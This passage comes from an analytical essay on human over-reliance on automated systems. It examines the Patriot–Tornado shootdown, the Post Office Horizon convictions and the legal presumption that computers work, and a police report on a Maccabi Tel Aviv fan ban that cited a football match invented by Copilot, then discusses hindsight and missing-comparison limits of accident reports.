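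The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. If the system had mistaken only one allied flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

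The board recommended giving operators more control, but the Tornado case suggests that this would not be enough by itself. The crew could already refuse to fire, which is the kind of power to intervene that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk civilian systems. But they had little information on which to base a refusal. The board also called for better identification equipment and better sharing of information between air defence systems, which would give operators something to check the software against. More human control could still lead to more deaths in a heavy attack if it slowed the response.

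### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

UK law discouraged people from questioning a computer. The Post Office used software called Horizon for the accounts of its branches, many of them run by subpostmasters. Horizon showed shortfalls that weren't real, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for the missing money. The prosecutors and the courts were the ones relying on the software, and a subpostmaster who knew that no money was missing had no authority to overrule it.

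Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use computer evidence in court had to show that the computer was working properly, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Prosecutions could fail if the evidence didn't meet this requirement. The Law Society Gazette writes that the Post Office "got its way" when the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the rule in 1997. Parliament repealed it, and courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

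Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, according to the Gazette. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. After that rule was repealed, courts presumed the computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The count starts before the repeal took effect, so this presumption may not explain every conviction.

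A defendant could in principle challenge the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office held much of that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office failed to disclose what it knew about the system to the people it was prosecuting, which left them without the means to rebut the presumption. The Post Office kept calling Horizon "robust" until 2019, when a group of claimants proved in court that it was unreliable. Courts overturned the first convictions in 2021, and a 2024 Act of Parliament quashed the rest. The journal reports more than 700 wrongful convictions in total.

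A presumption that computers usually work can also mislead people even when it is true. If accounting software reports a false shortfall in one of every 1,000 monthly accounts, and money really goes missing equally often, the software is right about 99.9% of the time, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A criminal court sees only the accounts with reported shortfalls, so it can infer little about the defendant's guilt from the software's general reliability.

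The Horizon case involved more than trust in a machine. A juror who heard no evidence of faults may have reasonably believed Horizon. An official who knew about the faults and kept quiet wasn't over-trusting the software. The Post Office also had an interest in winning its cases and defending its system, and the law let it rely on Horizon's figures without first proving they were sound.

The government has acknowledged the problem. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the law, sums up the legal presumption about computer evidence as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. The presumption still applied in February 2026, when the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting such evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).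 According to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, the minister Lord Stockwood has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

The main argument against restoring the old rule unchanged is that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working, a concern the Law Society of Ireland attributes to the ministry. A narrower rule could require anyone relying on a computer's output to hand over the record of the computer's known faults, and to prove its reliability only if that is seriously disputed. This would have helped subpostmasters without requiring expert evidence about every till receipt.

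The presumption is even less suitable for language models. An accounting program that reports a false balance has malfunctioned, but a language model can produce a false statement while working as designed.

### A football match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, a safety advisory group led by the city council advised Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets, the option West Midlands Police preferred. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the matter on 24 October. The report said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match had taken place.

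Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police's evidence at the Home Secretary's request. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that a police interviewee traced the false match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told Cooke's inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force hadn't used AI. According to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he told MPs that the error came from a Google search, then admitted in a letter on 14 January 2026 that it came from Copilot.

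A chatbot's invention reached an official police report, but the record doesn't show that it caused the ban. The group gave its original advice eight days before the written report, and the police briefing on the day of that advice didn't mention the invented match. Cooke thinks the commanders already had inaccurate information in mind when they chose their recommendation, but it's unclear whether this included the match.

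Copilot also accounts for only one of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists. West Midlands Police wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but the Dutch police told inspectors the figure was 1,200. West Midlands Police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into a river. The Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The GB News headline *West Midlands Police used AI to support Maccabi fan ban* gives AI a larger role than Cooke's findings support.

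Cooke concludes that confirmation bias influenced how the police assessed the fans and how strongly they argued for the ban. This bias explains the exaggerated accounts of Amsterdam better than it explains the invented match, since a fixture alone doesn't show how fans behaved. A simpler explanation for the match is that nobody checked it. Some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

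Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the error within minutes. The staff member who did the research, the commander who wrote the report and the senior officers who approved it could each have removed the match. The advisory group could have questioned it too, but Cooke found that the police had argued for the ban so forcefully that the group's members had little or no option but to accept it. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026) quotes Cooke's criticism of weak oversight and inattention to detail, "including at the most senior levels".

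An adviser has effective authority if changing its advice, while keeping the case the same, would change the decision. If Copilot had returned no match, the police would almost certainly have made the same recommendation, because they had already made it. The police and the advisory group decided whether the fans could come, and Copilot's answer only determined what one sentence of the report said.

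Individual responsibility has not been decided. The IOPC (2026), which investigates complaints about police conduct, announced in August that it was investigating five people, including Guildford, who had retired in January. It alleges that a staff member found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny. The IOPC notes that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

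### What a more sceptical person could have changed

Imagining a more sceptical person in the same position, with the same time, training and information, helps separate an individual's over-trust from the other causes.

| Case | More sceptical person | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Officer on watch | Would have checked Loran-C or the depth and probably avoided the grounding |
| Tornado | Patriot operator | Could have waited, but had little evidence that waiting was safe |
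| Horizon | Juror or judge | Could have doubted the figures, but lacked the evidence of faults |
| Horizon | Prosecutor | Could have investigated and disclosed faults before bringing charges |
| West Midlands | Author of the report | Would have removed the false match, but probably not changed the ban |

Individual over-trust explains more of the Royal Majesty accident than of the Patriot or jury cases, because the ship's second officer had contrary evidence, a working alternative and time to use it. Training him to cross-check would have addressed the problem directly. Telling a Patriot crew or a jury to be more sceptical would have achieved less without giving them better information. More scepticism could even do harm if operators hesitated over a real missile or jurors rejected sound accounts.

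### Hindsight, missing comparisons and several causes

Investigators know the outcome, which makes some signs look more important than they seemed at the time. Before the Royal Majesty hit the shoal, a yellow light was one report among many. The NTSB allowed for this in one instance. Fishing boats tried to call a cruise ship by radio almost two hours before the grounding, and the NTSB judged it reasonable that the second officer didn't respond, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was. But his belief came from the faulty display. Investigators will find no over-reliance if they excuse every sign that conflicted with the display, but it would be unreasonable to expect officers to investigate every stray light and radio call.

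Case reports also leave out the occasions when trusting the system worked. Imagine 10,000 voyages with automated navigation and 10,000 without it. Five of the automated ships run aground because officers trusted a faulty display, and 20 of the others run aground because officers miscalculated. Investigators would write five reports about over-reliance and none about the 15 groundings that automation prevented. The Defense Science Board's figures are unusual in including successful engagements and the number of friendly flights, but they don't show how many aircraft or missiles a less automatic system would have hit.

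A case report cannot measure how much of the harm came from trust. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the Tornado findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry concluded that a working identification reply would have prevented the engagement, and that the crew would probably have avoided it by waiting. Either change alone might have saved the aircraft, so there is no sensible way to divide the blame between them.

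The evidence behind a finding may also be limited or partly secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. The cruise line dismissed the Royal Majesty's second officer after the accident, and he was no longer available in the United States when investigators had further questions.

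Accident reports are also less independent of the experiments than they appear. The NTSB cited the 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh to explain why the officers monitored the GPS so poorly. The logs and testimony are new evidence of what the crew did, but the explanation comes partly from the laboratory, so citing the grounding as separate proof of that explanation would count some of the same evidence twice.
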